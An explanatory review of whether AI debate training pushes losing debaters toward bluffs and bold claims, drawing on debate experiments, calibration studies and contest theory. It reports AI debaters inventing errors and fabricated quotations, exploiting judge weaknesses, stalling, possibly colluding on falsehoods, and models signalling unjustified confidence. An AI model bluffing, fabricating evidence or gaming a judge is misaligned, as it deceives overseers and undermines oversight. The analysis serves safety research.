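# Does Debate Training Push AI Models Toward Risky, Bold Claims?

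## Debate training and the argument that it rewards gambling

Debate training is a method for training AI models in which two models argue before a judge and each is rewarded according to how far it convinces the judge. The judge may be a person or another model, and usually knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI, in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot check. Near the end of the paper, they worry that a losing debater may gamble, as losing players do in other games.

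The proposal starts by ranking tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are ones a person cannot perform but can still grade, such as steering a robot through a backflip with unfamiliar controls. The hardest tasks have answers that a person cannot grade either, because the reasoning is too long or the flaw too subtle. A second model could point out flaws, but the person may be unable to judge whether an alleged flaw is real. Debate lets objections and replies continue until the dispute comes down to something the human judge can settle.

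Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. Asked for the best destination, one debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument, which the debaters have steered towards each other's weakest points, instead of a list of every consideration for and against each place. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion's opening move is good, but can see who wins when two champions play the game out. OpenAI, announcing *AI safety via debate* (2018), compared the debaters to expert witnesses who argue before a jury.

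The case that debate rewards honesty depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as open to test. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a model that has trained long enough to play well will be honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists other conditions that must hold. Training has to come close to an equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could do better by changing its strategy. The models must not hold back strategies that would have earned reward. The judge's input must be reliable enough, and the rules must keep debaters from winning with arguments whose flaw neither side can find.

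The purpose of debate training, then, is to shape the model. The debate researcher Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debate gives no particular reason to believe the winning answer, but that training on many should produce a model that gives correct answers. After training, a user can take the model's answer and skip the debate, so what matters is which habits the model learned from the reward.

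### One training step

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on competition-style mathematics problems.

1. The model receives a problem. In the role of Alice it reasons in private, then writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, under a different prompt, takes the role of Bob. It reads the problem and Alice's visible solution and writes a short critique, with a penalty for running over a word limit.
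3. A weaker model acts as judge. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in Alice's favour, *r*, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that replies which earned more become more likely. The judge's weights never change.

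To compare replies fairly, Kenton and colleagues picked one turn at random, held the earlier turns fixed and sampled several replies at that point. They also tried a longer version in which Alice answered the critique before the judge voted. The reward never depended on whether the answer was right. They had reference answers, but in debate training they used them only to measure the results.

In self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs, a model trains against a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues adopted it for two reasons. Debate needs opponents of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute, and two copies of one model are equally strong. Self-play also makes each debater's task harder as the other improves.

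The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. In the DeepMind version the two rewards add up to one instead of zero, which gives the same incentives. The opposition is deliberate because, Irving and colleagues warn, debaters who could both be rewarded for looking honest together might collude on false statements that sound consistent.

### Who chooses the positions

Debates differ in how the debaters get the answers they defend, and this affects how often a debater has a bad case.

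When sides are assigned, the experimenter decides which answer each debater defends. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, many of them from a university debate team, argue about short stories that the judge could not read apart from brief quotations. One debater defended the correct answer to a question about the story and the other defended a wrong one. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate under the same arrangement. Assigning sides ensures that the debaters disagree, which is convenient for research, but it also requires one of them to defend a wrong answer.

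The 2018 proposal avoids this by letting debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same, so that "No one is forced to lie". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models this form as a game with two phases. Both debaters pick an answer at the same time, then take turns arguing, and the second debater's payoff is always the negative of the first's. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes an intermediate form called "open debate", in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and the other has to defend the opposite answer.

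A debate between a proposer and a critic is about a single answer. The DeepMind procedure above is an example, with Alice as proposer and Bob as critic. Bob earns reward only from votes against Alice, whereas in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic decides whether to agree with the proposer, and both can win. Buhl and colleagues have in mind another variant, in which the proposer breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and the critic assigns a probability to each.

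Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. Michael and colleagues introduced it with a consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where raters who cannot tell true from false reward whatever sounds true. In open consultancy, the consultant picks its own answer, which makes the comparison fairer. Consultancy also helps test whether competition causes gambling, because a consultant has no rival to fall behind. If consultants learn to bluff as much as debaters do, competition is a poor explanation of the bluffing.

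### The argument in five premises

Irving and colleagues begin with Go, where a player who believes they are behind has reason to start a large fight. The fight worsens the expected final score but raises the chance of winning, which is all that counts. The researchers expected the same in any debate where the judge simply names a winner. The extra risk need not be harmful, since a losing debater might look for a subtle argument that has some chance of being decisive. But lying and misleading also widen the range of outcomes. Kovařík and Carey likewise mention that a losing player might complicate a debate on purpose.

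To reach a prediction about trained models, the argument needs more than the comparison with Go. Written out, it has five premises:

1. A contestant who is behind gains from risk.
2. Debate pays like such a contest.
3. The debater can tell that it is behind.
4. A bold claim is an available gamble, and it survives rebuttal often enough to be worth making.
5. Training turns the gamble into a habit.

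A bold claim is extreme in content, or the debater states it with more certainty than its evidence supports. A gamble is a move that widens the spread of possible verdicts without improving the average verdict.

Taking risks might help a debater who is behind. Suppose the judge gives a debater a 30 per cent chance of being right, and the debater wins if that figure is above 50 per cent at the end. A careful speech that leaves it at 30 is certain to lose. A wild claim that moves it to 5 or 55, with equal chances, keeps the average at 30 but wins half the time. Theoretical work can show how general this is, and evidence from sports, investment tournaments and other contests can show whether people behave this way. The premise would be doubtful if contestants who trail usually took no extra risk, or took it and did worse.

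Whether debate rewards gambling depends on how the reward is set. Irving and colleagues, who raised the worry, also suggested a remedy, which is to let the judge give Alice any score between −1 and 1 and give Bob its negative. If the reward rises linearly with the judge's belief, the wild claim in the example gets the same average reward as the careful speech, and a risky move that lowers the average is a worse choice. Several experiments already use graded rewards. Kenton and colleagues reward debaters by their share of votes. Arnesen and colleagues tried rewards based on the judge's stated confidence, its logarithm and its log-odds. Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters by the logarithm of the judge's final probability, which heavily penalizes ending near zero. So the premise, as Irving and colleagues first stated it, does not hold in much of the research.

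The argument could still hold in a weaker form. If eight votes from one judge always agree, they amount to a single verdict, and a debater rewarded based on those votes is close to playing for a win or a loss. The comparison with a contest therefore holds up better than the formula suggests if the votes are nearly always unanimous, but not if they shift gradually as the arguments get stronger or weaker.

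Debaters can tell that they are behind more easily in some debates than in others. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters could see the probability that the judge reported after every round. In the DeepMind procedure, Bob sees no vote before writing and can judge his position only from Alice's solution. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) describes a way to test whether debaters know they are behind. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately stated how likely they were to win, from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two numbers should add up to about 100, and they can also be compared with the verdicts. Stated chances that follow the verdicts would support the premise that debaters know when they are behind. Chances that stay high on both sides would count against it without refuting it, because training can make a model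 respond to signs of a weak position, such as an opponent's solution that is correct at every line, even if the model estimates its chances poorly when asked.

The premise about rebuttal conflicts with the hope behind debate, which is that lies are harder to tell than to refute. If that hope is right, a debater who makes a false bold claim should usually lose, and one who is behind should look for a better gamble. As a safeguard against overstatement, Irving and colleagues add that debaters can be required to say how confident they are in each point, which lets an opponent attack a weak point stated too strongly. Much depends on who speaks last. Kovařík and Carey observe that a debater who is certain of getting no reply can make "much bolder claims". Bob has that certainty in the two-turn version of the DeepMind procedure, but not when Alice gets a rebuttal. When both sides give their closing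 speeches simultaneously, neither speech gets an answer. The most helpful evidence would be a comparison of how often the judge believes the same kind of false claim with and without a reply.

A gamble that sometimes works becomes a habit only if it raises the model's average reward in the positions where the model uses it, because training favours whatever gets the most reward on average over many debates. The opponent is also learning, and a bluff that works gives it practice in exposing bluffs, although Irving and colleagues also describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to catch lies, and one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. If the premise is right, bold claims should become more common during training, mainly among debaters who are behind. If they become just as common among debaters who are ahead, the likelier explanation is judge exploitation,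 in which the model has found systematic errors in the judge and gets more reward by using them whatever the state of the debate. The harm also depends on how far the habit spreads. A model that bluffs only as a critic does little damage to a user who sees only its answers, but the model uses the same weights in both roles, and Kenton and colleagues note that learning in one role may interfere with learning in the other.

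A critic who faces a correct answer is the clearest case of a debater who starts at a disadvantage. When Alice's answer is right, Bob gets no reward from an accurate verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but they still rewarded Bob only for votes against them. As the proposer improves, more of the critic's debates start this way. A debater assigned the wrong side has the same problem, whereas the critic in Elasky and colleagues' setup can avoid it by agreeing.

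Even here, a losing critic's invented objection can be judge exploitation, as defined above, rather than a gamble. A critic with almost none of the judge's votes has almost nothing left to lose, so making up an error raises its average reward if the error occasionally sways the judge.

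## Telling bold claims, overconfidence and gambles apart

When a losing critic invents an error, the false statement and the verdict in the transcript are not enough to tell whether the critic gambled, exploited a weakness of the judge or sincerely misread the solution. Separating these explanations requires measuring how extreme a claim's content is, how certain it sounds and how much it widens the range of possible verdicts. A claim can score high on one of these measures and low on the others.

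### What to measure

A claim's content is extreme when it would surprise someone who knows the subject but has not heard the argument. In a debate about a proof, "line 4 divides by zero" is more extreme than "line 4 skips a step". A researcher can show the claim to several informed readers, without the speech around it, and ask each how likely it is to be true. The lower their average estimate, the more extreme the content.

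A debater expresses certainty through wording, such as "clearly" or "possibly", and through any number it attaches to a claim. Readers can rate this certainty from 0 to 100. To find out whether it exceeds the evidence, a researcher also needs the debater's own estimate, which they can ask for privately, with no reward at stake. What a model signals and what it has reason to believe can differ widely. *The Confidence Game* (2026) told a model its true chance of being right on each task and let it choose how much confidence to signal to a user, who then decided whether to delegate the task. When the chance was low and game theory predicted that the model would always signal high confidence, it did so about 72 per cent of the time. The model could not have been mistaken about its chances, because it had been given them.

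An overconfident debater, by contrast, believes the claim that it overstates. A bluffing debater may say exactly the same thing, but it has no good grounds for the claim and hopes that nobody will expose it. The private estimate also helps tell these two apart. If a debater has claimed an error that doesn't exist and still defends the claim when it has nothing to gain, it is probably mistaken. If it drops the claim, it was probably bluffing.

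A single transcript can't show the spread of verdicts, because the spread includes verdicts that the debate could have led to but didn't. To estimate it, a researcher can stop a debate before the speech in question, continue it many times with the bold speech and many times with a careful one, and record the judge's probability at the end of each run. The judge in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues would suit this method, since it answers with a debater's name and a percentage. Asking a judge to vote eight times on one finished transcript, as in the DeepMind procedure, captures only the judge's randomness. It doesn't measure whether the opponent would notice the flaw, which may be the main risk in a bluff.

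A bold style also doesn't guarantee a wide spread of results. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 played aggressively for stakes against more cautious models. It won more often than any other model in these mixed games, but its average winning stack was 130, down from 413 in games against copies of itself. Its aggression brought frequent small wins rather than the occasional large wins expected of a gambler.

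### Gambles, judge exploitation and risk-shifting

Suppose a careful speech would lead the judge, on average, to assign probability *p* to the debater being right. A gamble makes the judge's probability vary more widely around *p* without raising the average, while judge exploitation raises the average through a systematic error by the judge, such as trusting anything that looks like a citation. The definition of exploitation includes the error because a good argument also raises the average.

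Wins and losses alone cannot distinguish a gamble from a reliable trick, because both can make a debater win more often. The wild claim in the earlier example was a gamble that won half the time without changing the average verdict.

The judge's probabilities can be used to test whether gambling alone explains a debater's wins. Suppose a debater wins whenever the judge's final probability exceeds 50 per cent, and gambling leaves the average probability at *p*. The debater must then win less than 2*p* of the time, because winning more often would lift the average above *p*. A gambler with an average of 30 per cent can therefore win almost 60 per cent of debates, but one with an average of 5 per cent must win fewer than 10 per cent. If critics whose careful speeches average 5 per cent win a quarter of their debates by inventing errors, the inventions must be raising the average probability,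 so gambling cannot be the whole explanation.

A debater is risk-shifting if it takes more risk because it is behind, or less because it is ahead, and bluffing unconditionally if it bluffs equally often in every position. Comparing the rate of bluffing with the judge's current probability does not reliably distinguish the two, because debaters who are behind are more often defending a wrong answer and have fewer true things to say, which could by itself make them bluff more. A better experiment would keep the question, the side and the earlier speeches the same and change only what the debater hears about the judge. One version would tell it that the judge gives its answer a 20 per cent probability, and the other would say 80 per cent. If the debater bluffs more at 20 per cent, being behind is the cause.

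### Four difficult cases

Suppose Alice, the proposer, cites a theorem, and Bob, the critic, correctly says that it has a known counterexample. Bob's claim is bold because its content is extreme, but he has grounds for it and is not bluffing. The verdicts may vary more if some judges check the counterexample and others dismiss it. Still, the claim is not a gamble if it raises the average verdict, and a judge who believes it makes no error. A rule that penalized every extreme claim would also penalize discoveries like Bob's, which debate is meant to bring out.

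Now suppose Bob finds a real division by zero and announces it in capital letters. The capitals don't change the content, and the evidence may fully justify his certainty. But if the judge gives the point extra weight because of the capitals, Bob has exploited the judge without saying anything false. AI judges may well react this way. When two models discussed their answers in *CRAwDAD* (2025), each was more likely to adopt the other's answer when the other was more confident, although the confident critiques may also have been better.

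An invented quotation can be modest in content. A debater who fabricates a line in which a character goes home early claims nothing remarkable, but by using quotation marks the debater expresses certainty that the story contains those words. If the debater knows that it doesn't, the quotation is a bluff. Trained critics have produced invented quotations. Arnesen and colleagues told their judge in its prompt that genuine quotations appear inside special tags, so the judge can recognize an invented one by its missing tags. A debater who invents a quotation loses support if the judge always checks for the tags. Inventing one is judge exploitation if the judge never checks, and it can be a gamble if the judge checks only sometimes and the gains and losses cancel out.

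A search for dramatic language would miss two kinds of stalling. The first uses vague arguments that are neither extreme nor certain. Suppose the judge gives Bob 20 per cent, Bob raises a string of loosely related doubts, and the judge gets confused and moves to 50. Bob's average has gone up because the judge wrongly treats confusion as a reason to call the debate even, so this is judge exploitation. A debater who is ahead might instead stall by repeating safe points until the turns run out. This narrows the spread of verdicts, so it is the opposite of a gamble.

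### Whether debaters know that they are losing

Risk-shifting requires a model to have some signal that it is behind. Prasad and Nguyen looked for such a signal in 60 debates between ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Qwen. The six motions concerned policy, such as whether the G20 countries should have to join a single carbon market. Each side gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. Both sides wrote simultaneously in each round, so a model writing its rebuttal had read only the opponent's opening. The models stated their chances of winning as private bets. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model faced a copy of itself.

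| Debates | Mean estimate after opening | Mean estimate after closing | Both sides above 75 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Against a copy | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Against a copy, with the chance stated as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Against a copy, with bets visible to both | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

In most debates between different models, at least one side was far too optimistic about winning, since only one side can win. Reading the opponent's case made the models more confident on average. In debates against a copy of themselves, their confidence rose by 11 points, but by only 3 when a prompt asked them to think through why the opponent could win.

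The rise from 50.0 to 57.1 is weaker evidence than it looks. About half of it comes from two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-max, which opened at 36 and 43 despite the instruction and closed at 54 and 62. Two others, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, opened and closed at about 50. The bets are also an imperfect measure of belief, because the models won or lost tokens on them and the most profitable bet may differ from the debater's real estimate. One model expected its opponent, a copy of itself, to bet high and concluded that it should bet the maximum. Such cases seem to have been uncommon, since a separate model judged 94 per cent of the bets in debates between different models to be consistent with the debaters' private reasoning.

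Human debaters overestimate their chances too. Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with the US college debaters that Meer and Van Wesep (2007) studied in *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*. The students put their chances at 65 per cent on average, but their estimates varied much more than the models' did. The standard deviation was 35 points for the students and 8 for the models' opening bets in debates between different models. With estimates that varied so much, the students may have recognized some hopeless rounds. Meer and Van Wesep found that students remained overconfident as they gained experience, but predicted their results more accurately.

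Part of the human bias comes from being given a side to defend. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions that assign sides at random. They paid debaters for accurate forecasts of whether the proposition would win most of the other debates on the same motion. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters on the proposition side rated its chances about 6 points higher than their opponents did. After an hour of argument, the gap was about 8 points, so hearing the other side had not narrowed it, though the gap was small. Because the forecasts excluded the debater's own debate, they reflect belief in the strength of a side rather than in one's own chance of winning.

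A more serious limit of the study of the ten models is that the motions have no known right answer, and Prasad and Nguyen could not establish who had won. Their panel of AI judges was unanimous in only 38 per cent of the debates, and it gave 72 per cent of them to the side opposing the motion. The bets therefore show that models overestimate their chances on average, but not whether the models that bet less also lost more often, which matters more for risk-shifting. The researchers ran the experiments between February and May 2025 and did not train any of the models to debate.

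### Later tests on newer models

A debater could overestimate its chance of being right by 30 percentage points on every position and still know which positions are weaker. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) measures both overconfidence and ranking in mathematical research. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after an audit, it estimated its chance at 62 per cent on average but settled 10 per cent. Its estimates were better at ranking the conjectures. In a random pair of one settled and one unsettled conjecture, the settled one had the higher estimate about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

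In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that most of the models they tested were also better than chance at ranking coding tasks by how likely they were to succeed, but all were overconfident. A debater also needs to notice problems as they develop, and the evidence that models can do this is weaker. On long programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only four of ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end of a task than at the start.

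Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They interrupted programming runs partway through and asked another instance of the same model how likely the run was to succeed. Confidence fell during 71 per cent of the GPT runs and 97 per cent of the Claude runs, but it fell about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop gave almost no information about the outcome. Asking reviewers to look for bugs in finished solutions helped somewhat. Ordinary reviewers gave 72 per cent of the failed solutions at least a 70 per cent chance of being correct, compared with 45 per cent for reviewers asked to look for bugs. With GPT, though, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions equally.

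None of these tasks has an opponent, but Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite play a form of chess in which each side can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another. The model captured 62 pieces that it had rated more likely than not to be royal, and only one was. This result is probably extreme, because easily captured pieces are seldom royal and an earlier comparison found this model the worst calibrated of 15.

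Argument between models does not seem to correct their confidence much either. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a model's confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with its confidence in the first round and only 0.10 with being right. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones when it revised them alone, but only 1.4 points when it debated them with others. The models in both studies discussed a shared question rather than competing before a judge, so the results are only indirect evidence about debate training.

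Models do respond to direct information about the judge. When models could choose a side in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), they tended to favour the position that the judge already held. They may have anticipated which side would win or been inclined to agree with the judge.

Models' own reports give little support to the premise that a debater can tell when it is behind. How much this weakens the case that debaters gamble depends on how they come to do it. A debater might gamble deliberately, estimating its chance of winning and taking risks when the estimate is low. Barkan and colleagues offered models paid coding tasks with a penalty for failure, and found that the models chose almost rationally given their inflated estimates. If a debater chose the same way, and put its chance of winning at 70 per cent when it was really 20, it would play safe because it believed it was ahead.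 Overconfidence would then reduce risk-shifting. It can also affect how hard a contestant tries, as *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2026) shows in a theoretical model.

Training can also produce the habit without any such calculation, and a cue that ranks positions only slightly better than chance might be enough. None of the experiments above tested this on debaters trained on verdicts from a judge. The most direct test would compare a trained debater's estimates and bluffs with the judge's verdicts on questions with known answers.

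Even a debater with no cue about whether it is ahead or behind could learn to gamble if its role usually starts behind. Suppose a critic faces a correct answer in 80 of every 100 debates. Bluffing raises its chance of winning those 80 by 10 percentage points and lowers its chance of winning the other 20 by 30 points. A critic that always bluffs would, on average, gain 8 wins and lose 6 per 100 debates, so training would favour bluffing, and the critic would bluff just as often when it was ahead.

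## Why a contestant who is behind can gain from risk

Suppose Alice and Bob each finish a contest with a score, and the higher score wins. In a debate, the score would be how convincing the judge finds each side. Bob expects to finish *d* points behind. His score varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ, which he can choose by playing more or less boldly. All other uncertainty, such as Alice's form and the judge's attention, adds variation with a standard deviation of *s*.

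Bob wins if luck favours him by more than *d* points. If the two kinds of luck are independent and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, their variances add up, and total luck has a standard deviation of √(σ² + *s*²). Bob's chance of winning is therefore

Φ(−*d* / √(σ² + *s*²)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A larger σ brings the fraction closer to zero. If Bob is behind, this raises his chance towards 50 per cent, though never above it. If he is ahead, *d* is negative and the same change lowers his chance towards 50. Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, prove this for two workers of unequal ability who compete for a prize, and note that the difference in ability can also stand for a lead.

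Let *d* and *s* both equal 1. Bob wins 16 per cent of the time if he plays as safely as possible (σ = 0) and 33 per cent if he chooses σ = 2, although his average score is the same. To see why, suppose Bob can toss a coin to gain or lose one point. If he wins the toss, he draws level and his chance of winning rises from 16 to 50 per cent, but if he loses it, he is two points behind and his chance falls to 2 per cent. He stands to gain 34 percentage points and to lose only 14, because he had little chance to begin with. For Alice, who is one point ahead, the same toss would turn an 84 per cent chance into 98 or 50 per cent, which is worse on average.

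Bob can gain even from a gamble that lowers his average score. If choosing σ = 2 lowers his average by *c* points, his chance of winning becomes Φ(−(1 + *c*)/√5). This equals his chance with safe play when 1 + *c* = √5, or *c* ≈ 1.24. He then expects to lose by more than twice as much as with safe play, but wins just as often. If *c* is smaller, he wins more often. In general, the break-even value of *c* is *d*(√(σ² + *s*²)/*s* − 1), which is proportional to how far behind he is.

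| Bob's position | Chance with safe play | Chance with σ = 2 | Break-even cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ahead | 84% | 67% | None: the gamble would have to add 1.24 |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 behind | 16% | 33% | 1.24 |
| 2 behind | 2% | 19% | 2.47 |
| 3 behind | 0.1% | 9% | 3.71 |

The benefit also depends on how much luck the contest already involves. If *s* is 5 instead of 1 and Bob is one point behind, he wins 42.1 per cent of the time with safe play and 42.6 per cent with σ = 2. A losing debater therefore has little reason to gamble when the judge's verdicts are largely random. The incentive is greatest when the judge is consistent and the debater would otherwise almost certainly lose.

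This holds even if Bob doesn't enjoy risk. A cautious investor turns down a fair bet because losing money hurts more than winning the same amount helps. But a contest with one prize has only two outcomes, so anyone who wants to win should choose whatever makes winning more likely. Seel and Strack (2012) make this point about their model in *Gambling in Contests*, where the best choice does not depend on the players' attitude to risk. The same is true when a win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns 0, because the average reward is then the chance of winning. It may not hold if rewards are graded.

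### Why evenly matched contestants gamble too

In the normal model, Bob has no reason to gamble when the contest is level. This changes if contestants have more control over the distribution of their luck. Seel and Strack describe a casino tournament in which all players start with the same number of chips, bet against the house and cannot see each other's chips. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins the prize. In the mathematical version, each player's stack moves up and down at random, and the player decides when to stop. A player whose stack reaches zero is out.

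If the bets are fair, a player's average final stack equals the starting stack, but the player can spread the possible results around that average in almost any way. A player might stop after a small gain or hold out for a large one. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) lets each contestant directly pick any distribution of scores that has the required mean and never falls below zero.

Feng and Hobson (2016), in *Gambling in Contests with Random Initial Law*, explain why not betting is a poor strategy in such a contest. Suppose both players start with 100 chips and Alice keeps hers. If Bob makes fair bets until he has either 101 chips or none, he reaches 101 with probability 100/101, so he wins about 99 per cent of the time. He can use the same strategy against any total he can predict.

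In the two-player equilibrium, each player starts with 100 chips and is equally likely to finish with any total from 0 to 200. Against such an opponent, finishing with *x* chips wins with probability *x*/200. Because this probability rises in a straight line, a fair bet that keeps a player's total within that range neither helps nor hurts. Any plan made up of such bets averages 100 chips and wins half the time. Chips above 200 are wasted, because 200 already wins for certain. Neither player can do better by changing plans, but each must keep gambling so that the other has no fixed total to beat.

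Seel and Strack also solve the game for unequal starts. Suppose Alice has 100 chips and Bob has 60. Alice still spreads her results evenly from 0 to 200. Bob first bets until he reaches 100 or loses everything, and if he reaches 100, he continues as Alice does. With fair bets, he goes broke in the first stage 40 per cent of the time and wins the contest 30 per cent of the time. Bob takes more risk than Alice, but she also takes a lot, because if she kept her 100 chips, he could aim for slightly more than 100 and win almost 60 per cent of the time.

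Against Alice's equilibrium strategy, Bob wins 30 per cent of the time whether he gambles or keeps his 60 chips. He gambles because, if he didn't, Alice could stop gambling too and win every time. Risk therefore helps a trailing contestant most when the leader plays safe, and the advantage can disappear once the leader adapts. This matters more in self-play, where the leader has time to adapt, than in a single match.

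Under this model, trained debaters should gamble more when they are behind, but bold claims they make when level or slightly ahead may also be gambles.

Players keep gambling even when the bets are unfavourable. With a starting stack of 100 chips and a standard deviation of 1 per unit of time, Seel and Strack's formula implies that two evenly matched players each lose 1.5 per cent of their chips on average when the bets lose an average of 0.1 chips per unit of time. When the bets lose only 0.01, the players lose 8.6 per cent, because they bet for much longer. At 0.001, they lose 2.8 per cent. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) studied this pattern in the laboratory. If debaters behave similarly, slightly unfavourable bluffs could do more damage in total than very unfavourable ones, because debaters would use them more.

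Being behind is not always a reason to gamble, however. In Feng and Hobson's model, each player starts with a random number of chips that the opponent cannot see. If small stacks are more common than large ones throughout the range, no player gambles in equilibrium, even one who starts with very few chips. Against such opponents, each additional chip raises the chance of winning by less than the one before, so losing a fair bet would lower that chance by more than winning it would raise it. In the coin-toss example, Bob gained from risk because he knew roughly what score he had to beat, and reaching it would greatly improve his chance of winning. A debater who knows that its own case is weak but has little idea how strong the opponent's is may have no such target.

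### Effort and the size of the prizes

In many economic models, contestants choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In Hvide's model, from *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002), the only equilibrium combines excessive risk with low effort. The more the result depends on luck, the less effort can change it, so both contestants work less. Hvide shows that an organizer can restore effort and reduce risk by giving the top prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output rather than the highest output.

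The weaker contestant is usually advised to take risks, but the burden of effort can make playing safe the better choice. In Kräkel and Sliwka's model, both contestants work hardest when the total variance of luck equals the square of the difference in ability. If the squared difference is larger than the variance, the result is nearly settled, and adding luck makes both contestants work harder. The weaker contestant then wins more often but has to exert more effort. If the prize is large compared with the burden of effort, both work so hard that saving effort becomes the main concern, and the weaker contestant prefers to play safe. When the difference in ability is small, more luck reduces effort, so the stronger contestant may choose high risk to save effort.

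In *Risk Taking and Investing in Electoral Competition*, Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2009) add that a favourite may take risks so that luck decides the campaign, which discourages the underdog from investing in it. In *Optimal risk taking in an uneven tournament game with risk averse players*, Kräkel (2008) finds that risk can affect the two sides' efforts so differently that an underdog wins more often by taking less of it.

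These exceptions probably matter little for debate training, because the rewards usually don't penalise effort. The DeepMind procedure is a small exception, since it penalises long critiques. Without a penalty for effort, risk matters only through its direct effect on the chance of winning, which favours risk-taking by the weaker side.

When more than two people compete, the risk they take depends on how the prizes are divided. Suppose four contestants can choose any spread of scores with an average of 100. If only the best one wins a prize, the equilibrium scores in the model of Fang and colleagues run from 0 to 400, and half are below 50. Contestants accept many poor results for a small chance of an excellent one. If everyone except the worst wins the same prize, scores run from 0 to only 133, and half are above 117. Contestants then mostly aim to stay just above the average and take a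 small risk of a very low score. Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, prove more generally that more unequal prizes lead to a riskier spread of results in the Seel–Strack contest.

An organizer may still want unequal prizes. In *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025), contestants choose their effort and then add any luck that leaves their average output unchanged. For a wide range of effort costs, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the highest average output. In most of the cases studied, it also makes output more variable. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) reaches a similar result when contestants can raise their average output at a cost. Both models predict more effort than Hvide's does, but they also predict that strong competition brings more risk.

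A debate has only two sides, which removes this way of controlling risk. Nutz and Zhang's analysis implies that, with two contestants, the size of the difference between the rewards for winning and losing has no effect on how they gamble. Raising the reward for a win from 1 to 10, or adding a fixed penalty for losing, doesn't change which approach is more likely to win. To discourage gambling, a designer has to change how the reward depends on the judge's verdict, or make the gamble less likely to succeed.

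### When overconfidence reduces risk

Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025) show in *Less Risk, More Effort* that overconfident contestants may take fewer risks, not more as people often assume. In their model, two equally able contestants choose between a safe and a risky approach and then decide how hard to work. Each overestimates how much its own ability contributes to its score, so each believes it is the favourite. A favourite has reason to play safe because it has a lead to protect. But as in Hvide's model, high risk also lets contestants work less, so their choice depends on how much they overestimate themselves.

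In Jacober and Santos-Pinto's example, luck has a standard deviation of 2 points under the safe approach and 4 under the risky one. Both contestants choose the risky approach if they overestimate themselves by less than about 0.93 points and the safe one if they overestimate themselves by more than about 0.96, so a fairly modest error can change their choice. An overconfident contestant facing an equally able rational one may take less risk than its opponent but never more.

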